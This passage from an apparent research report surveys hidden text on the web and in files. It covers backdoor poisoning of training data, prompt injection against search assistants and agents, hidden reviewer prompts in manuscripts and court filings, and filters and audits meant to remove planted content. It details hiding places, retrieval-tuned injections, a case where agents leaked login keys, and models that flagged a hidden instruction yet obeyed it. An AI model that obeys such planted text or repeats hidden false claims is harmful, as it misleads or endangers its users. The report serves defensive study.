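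The experiments mostly agreed. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions produced no German. The effect also occurred without number lists or a second model. After fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names, all given in answer to requests from Michael, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the nineteenth century at most 10 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9 percent when the prompt mentioned Michael.

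A developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch of documents and finds nothing wrong can't be sure the batch is harmless, because the same documents may affect a model differently when mixed with the rest of the data.

It is less clear whether this applies to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues didn't test. They needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to backdoor Qwen3-8B. When an average batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poison in a web corpus would usually be much rarer than that. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment by Souly and colleagues, nearly every batch would have contained no poisoned examples.

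### The missing experiment

The most relevant experiment would hide text on real web pages, collect the pages with a crawler, run them through a real extractor and filters, pretrain a model on the resulting text, and test the model after post-training. None of these studies did all of this. Researchers have tested the steps separately, with different kinds of text.

| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
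|---|---|---|
| Crawlers collect hidden text | Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions in Common Crawl | A count of hidden claims and triggers |
| Extractors keep it | The tools' documented rules, and tests with visible comments | Measured rates for hidden text |
| The page passes the filters | Graf and colleagues' simulation, and one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb | A test with hidden text inside ordinary articles |
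| The text changes a base model | Souly and colleagues; Graf and colleagues | Poison that arrived from a web page |
| The change survives post-training | Zhang, Rando and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Larger models and smaller amounts of poison |

Multiplying these results together would be misleading, because text that does well at one stage often does badly at another. The best evidence that a small number of documents can change a model comes from gibberish, which quality filters and rewriting are more likely to remove. Natural-sounding claims about companies survive both more easily, but fine-tuning removed most of their effect in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained.

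Hu and colleagues' documents come closest to combining the two strengths, since they are readable prose and their effects survived post-training. If someone hid one such document on each page of a large site, and each had the rough 11 percent chance of inclusion estimated earlier for FineWeb's filters, getting 2,500 into the corpus would take about 22,000 pages. In a single experiment, that many documents produced a backdoor that worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. Matching the 500,000 documents behind the main result would take more than four million pages.

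Developers could test the last two links at full scale without waiting for an attack. Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs, using several different amounts of poisoned text, and check which backdoors remain in the finished model. This would show how much poisoned text a commercial model can be trained on without effect, but not how much could reach the model from a hidden paragraph on a web page.

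## What happens when a search assistant reads hidden text?

Current assistants seldom obey instructions hidden on web pages, but several will repeat a hidden false statement as fact. In an October 2026 test with a Word document, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot each did so ten times out of ten.

A planted document has a better chance of changing an answer through retrieval than through training. Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to train a backdoor into a model. A search assistant may base an answer on only five passages, so one planted passage can be a fifth of its evidence. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a single document was enough to produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. It also points out that standard systems generally treat retrieved text as reliable, so a page usually doesn't go through the quality filters and deduplication that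 remove so much from a pretraining corpus. The effect is immediate, but it lasts only as long as the planted text stays in the index.

### Getting retrieved

The system first has to find the planted text. Many systems split documents into passages and use an embedding model to turn each passage and the user's question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. They score each passage by how closely the direction of its vector matches that of the question's vector.

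A search assistant gives its model the passages with the highest scores. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues added malicious instructions to 11 standard document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved them, because genuine documents on the subject always scored higher. After the researchers tuned the planted text to match a particular question, systems retrieved it almost every time, for as little as 21 cents per question. In one test, a single tuned email led a group of agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to send out secret login keys in more than 80 percent of attempts.

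Those were separate documents that had to rank on their own. A sentence hidden in a genuine article has an advantage, because the visible text can make the page rank. Whether the sentence reaches the model depends on how the system divides the page. *Confundo* (2026) notes that web pages are usually long enough that the software splits them into chunks. A sentence hidden in the footer may end up in a chunk that no question retrieves, while one in the middle of a relevant paragraph will probably be sent to the model with that paragraph. If the user asks for a summary of a particular page, the hidden text doesn't have to rank.

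*Confundo* also suggests that site owners could hide misleading text on their own pages, so that anyone who copies the pages into a retrieval system without permission gets wrong answers. A search assistant that cites the page properly would receive the same text and might pass the misleading information on to its users.

### How unusual characters affect search

Search software often compares strings of characters, and invisible or lookalike characters can break the match. For example, "museum" contains four runs of three letters: "mus", "use", "seu" and "eum". Inserting an invisible character between each letter and the next breaks up all four. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, measured how many such runs a document shared with an altered copy. Zero-width characters reduced the similarity to 0.000, and cleaning the text restored it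 to 0.999.

In 2023, Boucher and colleagues tested what this does to search engines. They published altered copies of articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, and got Google and Bing to index them. They also loaded the whole encyclopedia into Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. If *S*(*x*) is the list of results for an ordinary query and *S*(*x*′) is the list for the same query with altered characters, they measured the disruption as

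1 − |*S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*x*′)| / |*S*(*x*)|.

This measure is zero when the altered query returns all the same pages as the original and one when it returns none of them. All three engines were vulnerable, as were the early chatbots that Microsoft and Google added to their search engines.

The researchers distinguished two uses of altered characters. One is to hide a page from people who search for it normally, which might suit someone who must publish a patent or a court disclosure but doesn't want anyone to find it. The other is to bring up a chosen page for people who copy an altered word from a social media post and paste it into the search box, while anyone who types the word gets the ordinary results. Google and Bing may have changed how they clean text since 2023.

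### Trials with instructions from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the instructions that site owners have put on the web. They drew 100 different instructions at random from their collection and gave each instruction's page to 13 models in four formats, with a request to summarise it. This made 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every response. The models obeyed the instruction in only 81 runs.

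| Format of the page | Obeyed the instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML with its tags | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. HTML shows that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be transparent, so the model may infer that it isn't part of the article.

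The errors make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. Both formats are long, and some pages exceeded the amount of text a model could take in at once. A model that fails before it writes anything can't obey an instruction, so the study counted these runs as if the attack had failed. Leaving them out raises the HTML figure to

1.1 / (1 − 0.203) ≈ 1.4 percent.

That is still well below 3.9 percent, so errors explain only a little of the gap. Snapshots rarely caused errors and had the same low rate as HTML.

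The differences may also arise because some formats leave the instruction out. Plain text contains no response headers, and a snapshot may omit elements that the browser hides. A model that never received an instruction would count as having resisted it. If the sample included many header instructions, the true rate for plain text is higher than 3.9 percent.

Small models obeyed 8 percent of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups. In 800 runs across all formats, the two closed-source models obeyed five times and pointed out the instruction in a quarter of the runs. But noticing an instruction didn't always stop a model from following it. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction and obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

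Khodayari and colleagues caution that they tested one task, not complete web agents, which have their own prompts, tools and safeguards. Many of the real instructions were also poorly suited to the test. For instance, a model writing a summary can't act on a ban on training. The trials are good evidence about the instructions now on the web, but they probably underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

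### Instructions written for the test

Success rates were much higher when researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 short web pages, half clean and half with an instruction hidden in one of eight places. They gave two open models both the HTML and the visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary. One instruction told the model to write like a pirate.

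| Hidden place | Llama 4 Scout obeyed | Gemma 9B obeyed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| Script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four places | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 140 pages | 41 (29%) | 22 (16%) |

The other four places were a block with `display:none`, an encoded attribute, an image's alt text, and an aria-label, which gives screen readers a name for an element. The paper's summary cites aria-labels and alt text as examples of the danger, but neither produced any successes.

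The set-up explains part of the difference from the 1.1 percent for real pages in HTML. The pages were short, so they were unlikely to exceed a model's limit, and the hidden instructions were about how to write a summary, which the model was already doing. The results also apply only to systems that give the model raw HTML. In Writesonic's test, none of the six assistants could report a page's meta description, the most successful hiding place here, so instructions hidden there might not have worked on any of them.

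Alt text did work in a study that used a complete retrieval system. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) created 6,200 pages styled as social media posts and tested several older open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They prompted the models not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text.

| Carrier | Instructions followed |
|---|---:|
| Hidden text in the page | 34.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% |
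| Alt text | 27.8% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% |

The two studies probably disagree about alt text because their software and models differed. Guo and Wei chose carriers that commonly survive when a system reads a page. Changing the size of the passages altered the success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. Cleaning the HTML, normalising the characters and requiring a citation for every sentence together reduced the average success rate from 24.9 to 4.7 percent. About half of the remaining failures came from instructions in the visible text, which a filter for hidden content would not remove.

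### Instructions made only of invisible characters

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models on instructions written entirely in zero-width or tag characters. Each of 30 trivia questions carried an invisible instruction to give a different answer. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and three Claude models, all since superseded, and they produced 8,308 responses. In some runs they could write and execute code, and in some the system prompt contained hints about the hidden characters.

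| Condition | Responses that gave the hidden answer |
|---|---:|
| No code tool, no hints | At most 1.1%, depending on the model |
| Code tool, no hints | 0 to 11% |
| Code tool and decoding hints | Up to 100% |

A model with a code tool and enough guidance could write a short program to decode the characters. GPT-5.2 did this mainly for zero-width characters, while Claude Opus 4 did it more readily for tag characters, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which model a service uses. GPT-4o-mini almost never gave the hidden answer in any condition.

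The highest figures have little bearing on web pages, because the developer writes the system prompt and a page's owner can't normally add hints to it. The owner could put decoding rules on the page in hidden plain English, but could then write the instruction that way instead. The first two rows are therefore the relevant ones. The 11 percent in the second row is a concern because many assistants can now run code.

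Guo and Wei had far more success with zero-width characters, even without code tools. They probably used the characters to break up readable words, which a model can still understand, rather than to write the whole message.

### Manuscripts and court filings

People hide instructions in documents as well as web pages. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 papers on arXiv, a server for research manuscripts, that contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or tiny type. Ten of the papers asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three listed strengths to praise and told the model to present any weaknesses as minor. Several used almost the same words, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

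The count is a minimum because Lin searched for known phrases, and because an author can hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. This reply is convincing for these 18 papers, which all ask for favourable treatment. Torrielli and colleagues' watermarking experiment shows that a neutral trap is possible.

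Evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. Lin cites earlier research in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own trial, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Neither result shows that any of the 18 papers received a better review.

In the Connecticut lawsuit with instructions in three-point white type, there was no AI system to deceive, because the court doesn't use AI to process documents, 404 Media reports. The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., called it dishonest because the other side couldn't see it and respond, and compared it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the court revoked the plaintiff's right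 to file electronically, and describes this as probably the first such sanction in the United States.

In a Brazilian case, the court's AI system flagged hidden text. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the lawyers had to pay a $16,000 fine.

### Has the trick stopped working?

Some marketers think hidden instructions are already obsolete. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* argues that models now ignore them, just as search engines learned to ignore hidden keywords. The article relies mostly on Microsoft, Google and Meta's descriptions of their own defences. It also reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity did not follow the hidden instruction when asked to summarise the blog post that tells AI readers to print "cabbage" five million times. This is weak evidence, because the test used only one page with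 an absurd request, and the request opens with the phrase that filters are most likely to recognise.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a better test, though also a small one. In September 2026, Saxton published an imitation council page about bin collections that gave the price of a subscription as £52. The page contained six instructions for AI systems, five hidden and one in a visible note. These included instructions to run a command, email private files to an outside address and tell the user that the subscription was free.

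Four of the six instructions reached the model. The extractor dropped the HTML comment and the alt text but kept the `display:none` block, the white text, the one-pixel element and the visible note. Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the assistant gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them.

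Saxton still doesn't rely on the model to refuse, since the next page will have different wording. A separate program in his system prevents any session that has read a web page from writing files, sending messages or running commands. Guo and Wei's results support this caution. On 2,350 real web pages, adapting the wording of the instructions raised their success rate from 22.7 to 28.9 percent, though the models were much weaker than today's.

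Newer models therefore seem to resist crude instructions well. Search Engine Land describes the defence as treating hidden commands as regular words rather than orders. This doesn't stop a hidden false statement, which contains no orders and works when the model reads it as part of the page.

### False statements in uploaded files

Document loaders, the programs that turn files into text for a retrieval system, let many kinds of hidden text through. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) applied 19 hiding techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4 percent of 357 scenarios across five popular loaders. They also worked on complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

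*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* has the most recent results for widely used products. The researchers studied ten extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one picked up text that a reader wouldn't normally see. In October 2026, they gave eight assistants and coding agents specially made documents that contained no instructions. One was a compliance report with a hidden sentence that falsely claimed the company had passed a security audit. Another was a spreadsheet that stored a budget of 1,000,000 but was formatted to display it as $1,000.

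The table shows how often each product adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy, in ten attempts.

| Product | Company | Hidden false claim | Misleading number format |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0 | 10 |
| Codex | OpenAI | 10 | 9 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini | Google | 10 | 10 |
| Antigravity | Google | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | 10 | 10 |
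| GitHub Copilot CLI | Microsoft | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had one product that repeated the hidden claim every time and another that rarely or never did. The software that reads the file may therefore matter more than the company's model. However, the requests also differed, since the chat assistants had to summarise the file and the coding agents received a task suited to each document.

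All ten attempts used the same document, so a score of ten shows that a product is consistently vulnerable to that file, not that it would fail on every file. The test used uploaded documents rather than web pages, but a web extractor that keeps a hidden paragraph creates the same problem.

An assistant couldn't simply reject every file with hidden text. In the researchers' sample of real documents, 7 percent of Word files contained hidden text, and 71 percent of presentations had speaker notes, which don't appear in a slide show.

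## Can filters remove hidden content without damaging the corpus?

Filters can remove most invisible characters with little damage if they make exceptions for the languages and emoji that need those characters. Ordinary words hidden by a stylesheet are harder to remove, because finding them reliably requires a browser and a simple visibility test also deletes text that readers could reveal with a click. Planted claims that read like normal prose get past almost every defense, including rewriting by another model.

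### Testing what a browser displays

After a browser renders a page, a program can look up each element's final style, position and size, and which element is on top at any point. A filter can combine several tests of these properties.

| Test | Hidden text it catches | Legitimate text it may delete |
|---|---|---|
| Does the final style remove the element from view? | Paragraphs hidden by any stylesheet | Closed tabs, folding sections, menus for other screen sizes |
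| How opaque is it? | Transparent text | Text that fades in as the visitor scrolls |
| Where is it? | Text positioned off the screen | Later slides in a slideshow |
| Does it contrast with its background? | White text on white | Pale but readable text |
| Is something on top of it? | Text behind an image | Articles behind a cookie notice |

The contrast test uses the ratio

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

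where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The test is less reliable for text on a photograph, which has no single background colour.

The quickest option is the browser's built-in `innerText`, which leaves out elements that the page's styling removes from display. Unlike any of the ordinary extractors, it would drop the museum's note hidden by a separate stylesheet. But it would also drop a shop's product specifications in a closed tab on the page, and it would keep white text on a white background.

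A more careful filter could click each tab and keep whatever appears. That would preserve the specifications in the tabs but take longer, and a site's owner could still plant text in a collapsible section that few people would open.

Running a page's scripts isn't enough to remove hidden text without a visibility test. Graf and colleagues posted a comment on a test site, and resiliparse extracted the same text from the raw page and the rendered one. Their comment was visible, but an extractor that ignores the browser's style information would treat a hidden comment the same way.

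Rendering also takes a lot of time and bandwidth. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page's scripts. At that rate, rendering three billion pages in a month would require keeping about 35,000 pages open at all times. One server can handle many pages because most of that time is spent waiting, and a shorter wait would reduce the number of open pages. But the crawler must also download each page's stylesheets and scripts during the crawl, since archives usually lack the stylesheets. These downloads put more load on sites whose owners already complain about AI crawlers.

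### Extractors that use a language model

Some developers now use a small language model to find a web page's main text. In *AICC* (2025), Ma, Qiu and colleagues built a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens this way. Their extractor, MinerU-HTML, divides each page into blocks and gives a simplified version to a model with 600 million parameters. The model labels each block "main" or "other", and the software copies the main blocks from the original page.

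The model can output only those two labels, so it can't invent text. This probably also limits prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in the page could at most change some labels.

However, the simplified version leaves out most of the evidence that text is hidden. To reduce computation, the software keeps only the `class` and `id` HTML attributes, which means it deletes inline styles and the `hidden` attribute. The museum's four paragraphs would therefore be almost identical in the model's input, and the model would probably keep them all. Resiliparse's main-content mode is much simpler, but it would at least drop the paragraph with an inline `display:none`.

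The model's training doesn't make up for this. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng et al., 2025) describes how the same laboratory trained such a model on 986,442 pages. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the blocks, also using simplified pages without the styling. The software also shortens long paragraphs, in some cases to their first 200 characters, so a sentence hidden further on could enter the corpus without either model reading it.

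A developer could partly fix this problem by keeping the `hidden` attribute and any inline style that hides an element, which would add few tokens to each page. Text hidden by a separate stylesheet would still get through.

Labelling every page in Common Crawl would take too much computing time. The *Dripper* model processes 3.08 pages per second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a single A100 would need about 3,100 years to label all 300 billion documents. Ma and colleagues avoid this by grouping pages that share a template. They run the model on one page from each group and turn its labels into rules for the rest of the group. This leaves 1.2 billion pages for the model, or 0.4 percent of the total, which would take one processor about 12 years or a thousand processors less than a week.

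Rendering only one page per template might make visibility tests practical for a large corpus. Pages with the same template usually share a stylesheet, so a crawler could record which classes are hidden on the rendered page and delete elements with those classes from the others. This would miss hiding that is unique to one page, though simple rules can catch some of it when it is declared in the element's own tag.

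Developers have good reasons to adopt model-based extraction whether or not it removes hidden text. Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text from MinerU-HTML and from trafilatura, using the same filters. Across 13 tests, the models averaged 50.8 percent with MinerU-HTML's text and 49.7 percent with trafilatura's. MinerU-HTML's documents were also 16 percent longer on average, which helps developers who are short of text but makes them more likely to include hidden sentences.

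### Removing invisible characters

The simplest rule deletes every character that Unicode classifies as a format character. This removes zero-width characters, tag characters and direction controls, but not variation selectors. The rule is fast, and readers would notice no difference on most English pages.

In other languages the rule damages real text. Many Persian words need a zero-width non-joiner, and in Hindi and several other Indian languages, joiners control whether neighbouring consonants merge into one shape. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined translations of the same 1,012 sentences into 40 language varieties and found at least one of four zero-width characters in the ordinary text of 22. The rule also breaks some emoji. The emoji for a woman who works in technology is a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate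 pictures.

A better rule looks at the characters on either side and keeps an invisible character only where it has a job to do.

| Invisible character | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner or non-joiner | One at a time, between letters of a script that uses it; joiners also between emoji |
| Zero-width space | Next to letters of scripts written without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
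| Tag characters | Inside a valid flag emoji |
| Variation selector | Directly after a character that has a defined variant |
| Direction controls | In passages that include right-to-left text |

A filter's rule for deleting invisible characters should depend on the neighbouring letters, not the language of the page, because an English article may quote a line of Persian. Such a rule would delete zero-width spaces from the middle of English words and any message written in tag characters. A little abuse would still be possible, because the joiners that Persian and Arabic need can also hide data. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2008 method that uses them this way.

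Cleaning a corpus can leave a model less prepared for hidden characters in its input. *DeBERTa-ConPara*, a 2026 study of software that detects AI-written text, tested a program that removes format characters and replaces lookalike characters. Cleaning the text given to the trained detector was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data removed examples that could have taught the detector about such tricks. The researchers therefore trained on raw text and cleaned only the text the detector was later given to check. It is unclear whether the same holds for large language models, but a developer who strips these characters from a corpus should probably strip them from prompts as well.

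At least one company seems to filter invisible characters in its chatbot. Li, Eichler and colleagues asked three chatbots to repeat text containing each of their 130 invisible characters. DeepSeek returned all 130, and so did Mistral's Le Chat when the researchers typed the text in. ChatGPT returned only 32. The test can't show whether OpenAI's software removed the others before or after the model processed them, or how OpenAI cleans its training data.

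### Replacing lookalike characters

Unicode's table of confusable characters gives each character a standard substitute. Converting a string with this table produces its "skeleton", and two strings that look alike should have the same skeleton. Skeletons work well for comparing a suspicious web address with a real one, but converting a whole corpus to skeletons would ruin it. The table changes the digit 1 and capital I to lower-case l, and zero to capital O, so "In 2010" would become "ln 2OlO".

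Another approach is to flag words that mix scripts, such as "dream" with one Cyrillic letter, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. But this also flags legitimate words like "β-carotene", and it misses words written entirely in lookalike letters from another script, such as "cocoa" in Cyrillic.

Nemecek and colleagues measured how much hidden data text can still carry after each of these methods is applied. If a character has *k* forms that look the same or nearly the same, the choice among them can carry log₂ *k* bits. They averaged this over the characters in ordinary text, added the capacity of inserted zero-width characters, and calculated how much capacity remained after each kind of cleaning.

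| Cleaning method | Average hidden capacity left | Example of damage |
|---|---:|---|
| NFC normalisation | 99% | Almost none |
| Removing words' mixed-script lookalikes | 93% | "β-carotene" |
| NFKC normalisation | 83% | 10⁵ becomes 105 |
| Skeleton, keeping invisible characters | 68% | "In 2010" becomes "ln 2OlO" |
| NFC and deleting zero-width characters | 51% | Persian spelling, joined emoji |
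| Full skeleton, NFKC and uniform spaces | None they could detect | All of the above |

The mixed-script test leaves so much capacity because it detects only letters from other alphabets, and most substitutes for English letters are variants such as the wide letters used in East Asian text and the special letters used in mathematics. NFKC removed 96 percent of those variants but left 93 percent of the lookalikes from other scripts, including Cyrillic а, so a developer who wants to catch both kinds needs both methods.

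These percentages measure how much data someone could hide, which matters more for watermarks than for poisoning. An attacker may need only one unusual spelling as a trigger, so a method that removes half the capacity doesn't necessarily stop half the attacks. The confusables table is also sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Indian scripts, so the study may underestimate what remains in those languages.

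A safer rule for a corpus would replace a foreign letter with its Latin lookalike only when the result is a known word. It would correct "dream" spelled with a Cyrillic letter and leave "β-carotene" alone. It could still damage articles about lookalike characters, which need those characters in their examples, but such articles are rare.

Unusual characters can also come from AI systems. Nemecek and colleagues report that in 2025 the education company Rumi noticed narrow no-break spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Some people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Converting them to ordinary spaces does little harm, although French typography uses them before some punctuation marks.

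### Comments, sources and dates

Graf and colleagues propose three filters aimed at text that strangers add to other people's pages. They didn't test any of them.

The first would separate readers' comments from the main text, then delete them or hold them to a stricter standard. Existing tools can partly do this. Trafilatura has a setting that leaves comments out, and Resiliparse has one that controls whether comment sections count as main content. But the software has to recognise the comments. A Rust version of trafilatura looks for `class` and `id` names such as "comments" and "disqus_thread", so it could miss a section with an unusual name.

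Deleting comments would also remove useful discussion, such as corrections to an article or answers to a technical question. For this reason, annotators for Ma and colleagues' benchmark counted user comments and forum threads as main content. A model-based extractor that does well on that benchmark will keep more comments, including planted ones.

A filter could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 percent of pages, and at most 23 percent of those had open forms, so the filter would affect no more than about 0.8 percent of the crawl. It would mostly affect blogs, because about four-fifths of the open forms were on WordPress sites.

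Sampling these pages less often makes poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it. If they were sampled at a tenth of the usual rate, an attacker would need to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 into the training data, which an automated program could still do.

The remaining proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. This could catch a burst of planted comments on an old article. But it would also flag every legitimate new comment, and it needs an earlier copy of the page, which Common Crawl often lacks.

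None of the three filters would do much about text hidden by a site's owner. That text isn't in a comment section, the page may have no open form, and the text may have been there since the first crawl. Of the pages with AI instructions that Khodayari and colleagues could check, 66 percent already had such an instruction a year earlier. Even a comparison of the whole page would have treated those instructions as old text.

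### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training to improve the data, and the rewriting also changes any poison in the text.

Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filters. They planted four kinds of poison, split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below estimates how many poisoned documents an attacker would need going into the rewriting step for 250 to still contain the poison afterwards.

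| Poison | What had to survive | Survival | Documents needed for 250 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% | 21,000 |
| Repeated instructions | The exact repetition | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | 3,700 |
| Claims that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% | 380 |

The first two figures are rough because each is based on about three surviving documents. Even so, the difference between them and the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

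Claims survive because a paraphrase is meant to change the words but keep the meaning. "Boeing planes are safer" and "Boeing has the better safety record" make the same point, so a model trained on either can learn it. Random characters have no meaning to preserve, and exact repetition is lost when the wording changes. In the documents with harmful answers, the content of the answers survived 70 percent of the time, but the meaningless trigger that the backdoor needs usually disappeared.

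An attacker could respond by choosing a meaningful trigger. Hu and colleagues used a company's name in a file path and stated the rule about it as a fact. A rewriting model might keep such a sentence because it is meaningful, though Graf and colleagues didn't test one like it. To remove it, the model would have to assess whether the statement was true, which is much harder than improving the style.

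Rewriting may still weaken some claims that survive it. Nearly half of the surviving company claims lost their question-and-answer format, and in Graf and colleagues' larger models, claims in plain prose had almost no effect after fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked much better as prose, so a developer can't count on rewriting to weaken what it doesn't remove.

Li, Eichler and colleagues found that rewriting also removes invisible marks, but that changes requiring less computing, such as swapping in synonyms, left nearly all of them in place. They warn, however, that paraphrasing a whole dataset takes a lot of computing and lowers its quality. Ma and colleagues report that the main text of a page averages about 2,300 tokens, while labelling its blocks takes 383. Rewriting therefore requires about six times as much output as labelling. A rewriting model can also introduce errors,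 a risk that the two-label extractor avoids.

### What developers disclose

The pipelines published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly designed to produce cleaner articles and more usable text. Dolma 3 and NVIDIA's software both use resiliparse, which at best drops some of the text that the HTML marks as hidden. The AICC paper lists deduplication, language detection, quality rules, and blocklists of addresses and words, but no step that removes invisible characters. None of these pipelines checks whether the extracted text was visible in a browser. The six older pipelines that Li, Eichler and colleagues rebuilt left nearly every invisible character in place.

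Apple (2025) comes closest to a browser-based pipeline. In a technical report on its language models, Apple describes a crawler that loads full pages, runs their scripts and simulates user interactions, so it may be able to open tabs and folding sections. Apple also uses language models to extract the main text, especially from specialised documents. It says it does this to collect content that a simpler crawler would miss. It doesn't mention a visibility test, or say what share of its hundreds of billions of crawled pages it renders.

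Apple also relaxed some of its rule-based filters because they were discarding good text, and replaced them partly with quality-scoring models. This change probably does nothing to keep out well-written hidden sentences if the models use only the extracted text, which doesn't show whether a sentence was hidden.

Other companies may use stricter filters than any of these. Li, Eichler and colleagues note that companies have not disclosed the exact steps they use in commercial training. A company has some reason for secrecy, since an attacker could revise poisoned text until it passed a published filter. But the company could still publish how much hidden text its filters remove, and how much legitimate text they delete by mistake, without revealing the rules.

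## Can an audit of a finished corpus find text meant only for machines?

An auditor can find planted text in a finished corpus by searching for something specific, such as an invisible character or a phrase that many pages repeat. But no current method can show that a corpus is free of planted text. A hidden sentence in ordinary words looks like any other once an extractor has removed its styling, and text written to change a model may never have been hidden.

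A corpus audit is a systematic examination of a dataset's contents. Hidden text leaves different evidence in the training text, in the archived pages that text came from, and in the trained model.

| Object of the audit | Evidence it keeps | Evidence it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | The words and most unusual characters, sometimes with the page's address | Styling, tags and anything else that marked a sentence as hidden |
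| Archived HTML | Tags, comments, and hiding declared in the page itself | Separate stylesheets, and any different page the server sent to other visitors |
| Trained model | Changes in behaviour and a few memorised passages | The source of either |

In the museum example, the note appears in the extracted text as an ordinary sentence. The archived HTML also includes the note's class name, but the rule that hid the note was in a stylesheet that Common Crawl probably didn't save. A model trained on the note might give the right opening hours, but an auditor couldn't tell from that answer where the model learned them.

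An auditor needs a page's address to trace extracted text back to the archived page, and many corpora leave it out. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and could count web addresses in only five.

### Why reading a sample is not enough

Suppose a corpus of three billion documents contains 250 planted ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If an auditor reads *n* documents at random, the chance of finding at least one planted document is

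1 − (1 − 250 / 3,000,000,000)ⁿ.

In a corpus of three billion documents, reading 10,000 gives about a 0.08 percent chance of finding a planted one. An even chance requires reading about 8.3 million, which would take one person nearly 16 years at one document a minute, day and night. The assumed corpus size is realistic, since mC4-en, the largest corpus that Elazar and colleagues examined, has 3.9 billion documents. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a planted document on sight, which is optimistic if the planted part is one sentence in a long article.

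A clean sample is weak evidence that the corpus has no planted documents. Even if the corpus contained 900,000 of them, a sample of 10,000 documents would include none about 5 percent of the time.

Auditors need a program to search the whole corpus, but they can check its matches by reading a sample. Elazar and colleagues searched for strings that looked like personal data, then read 100 random matches of each type. In mC4-en, 92 percent of the apparent email addresses were genuine, but only 44 percent of the apparent IP addresses were. A search for hidden text needs the same check, because many of its matches will be harmless.

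### What published audits searched for

Published audits have mostly looked for problems other than hidden text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early audit of C4, found that patents, news and Wikipedia were its best-represented sources. It also found machine-generated text and questions from tests used to evaluate models. The audit then examined the pages removed by C4's list of forbidden words. The list was significantly more likely to exclude documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors, and many of the excluded pages were harmless, including medical articles and legislative debates about same-sex marriage. Automatically deleting every match in a search for hidden text could do similar damage.

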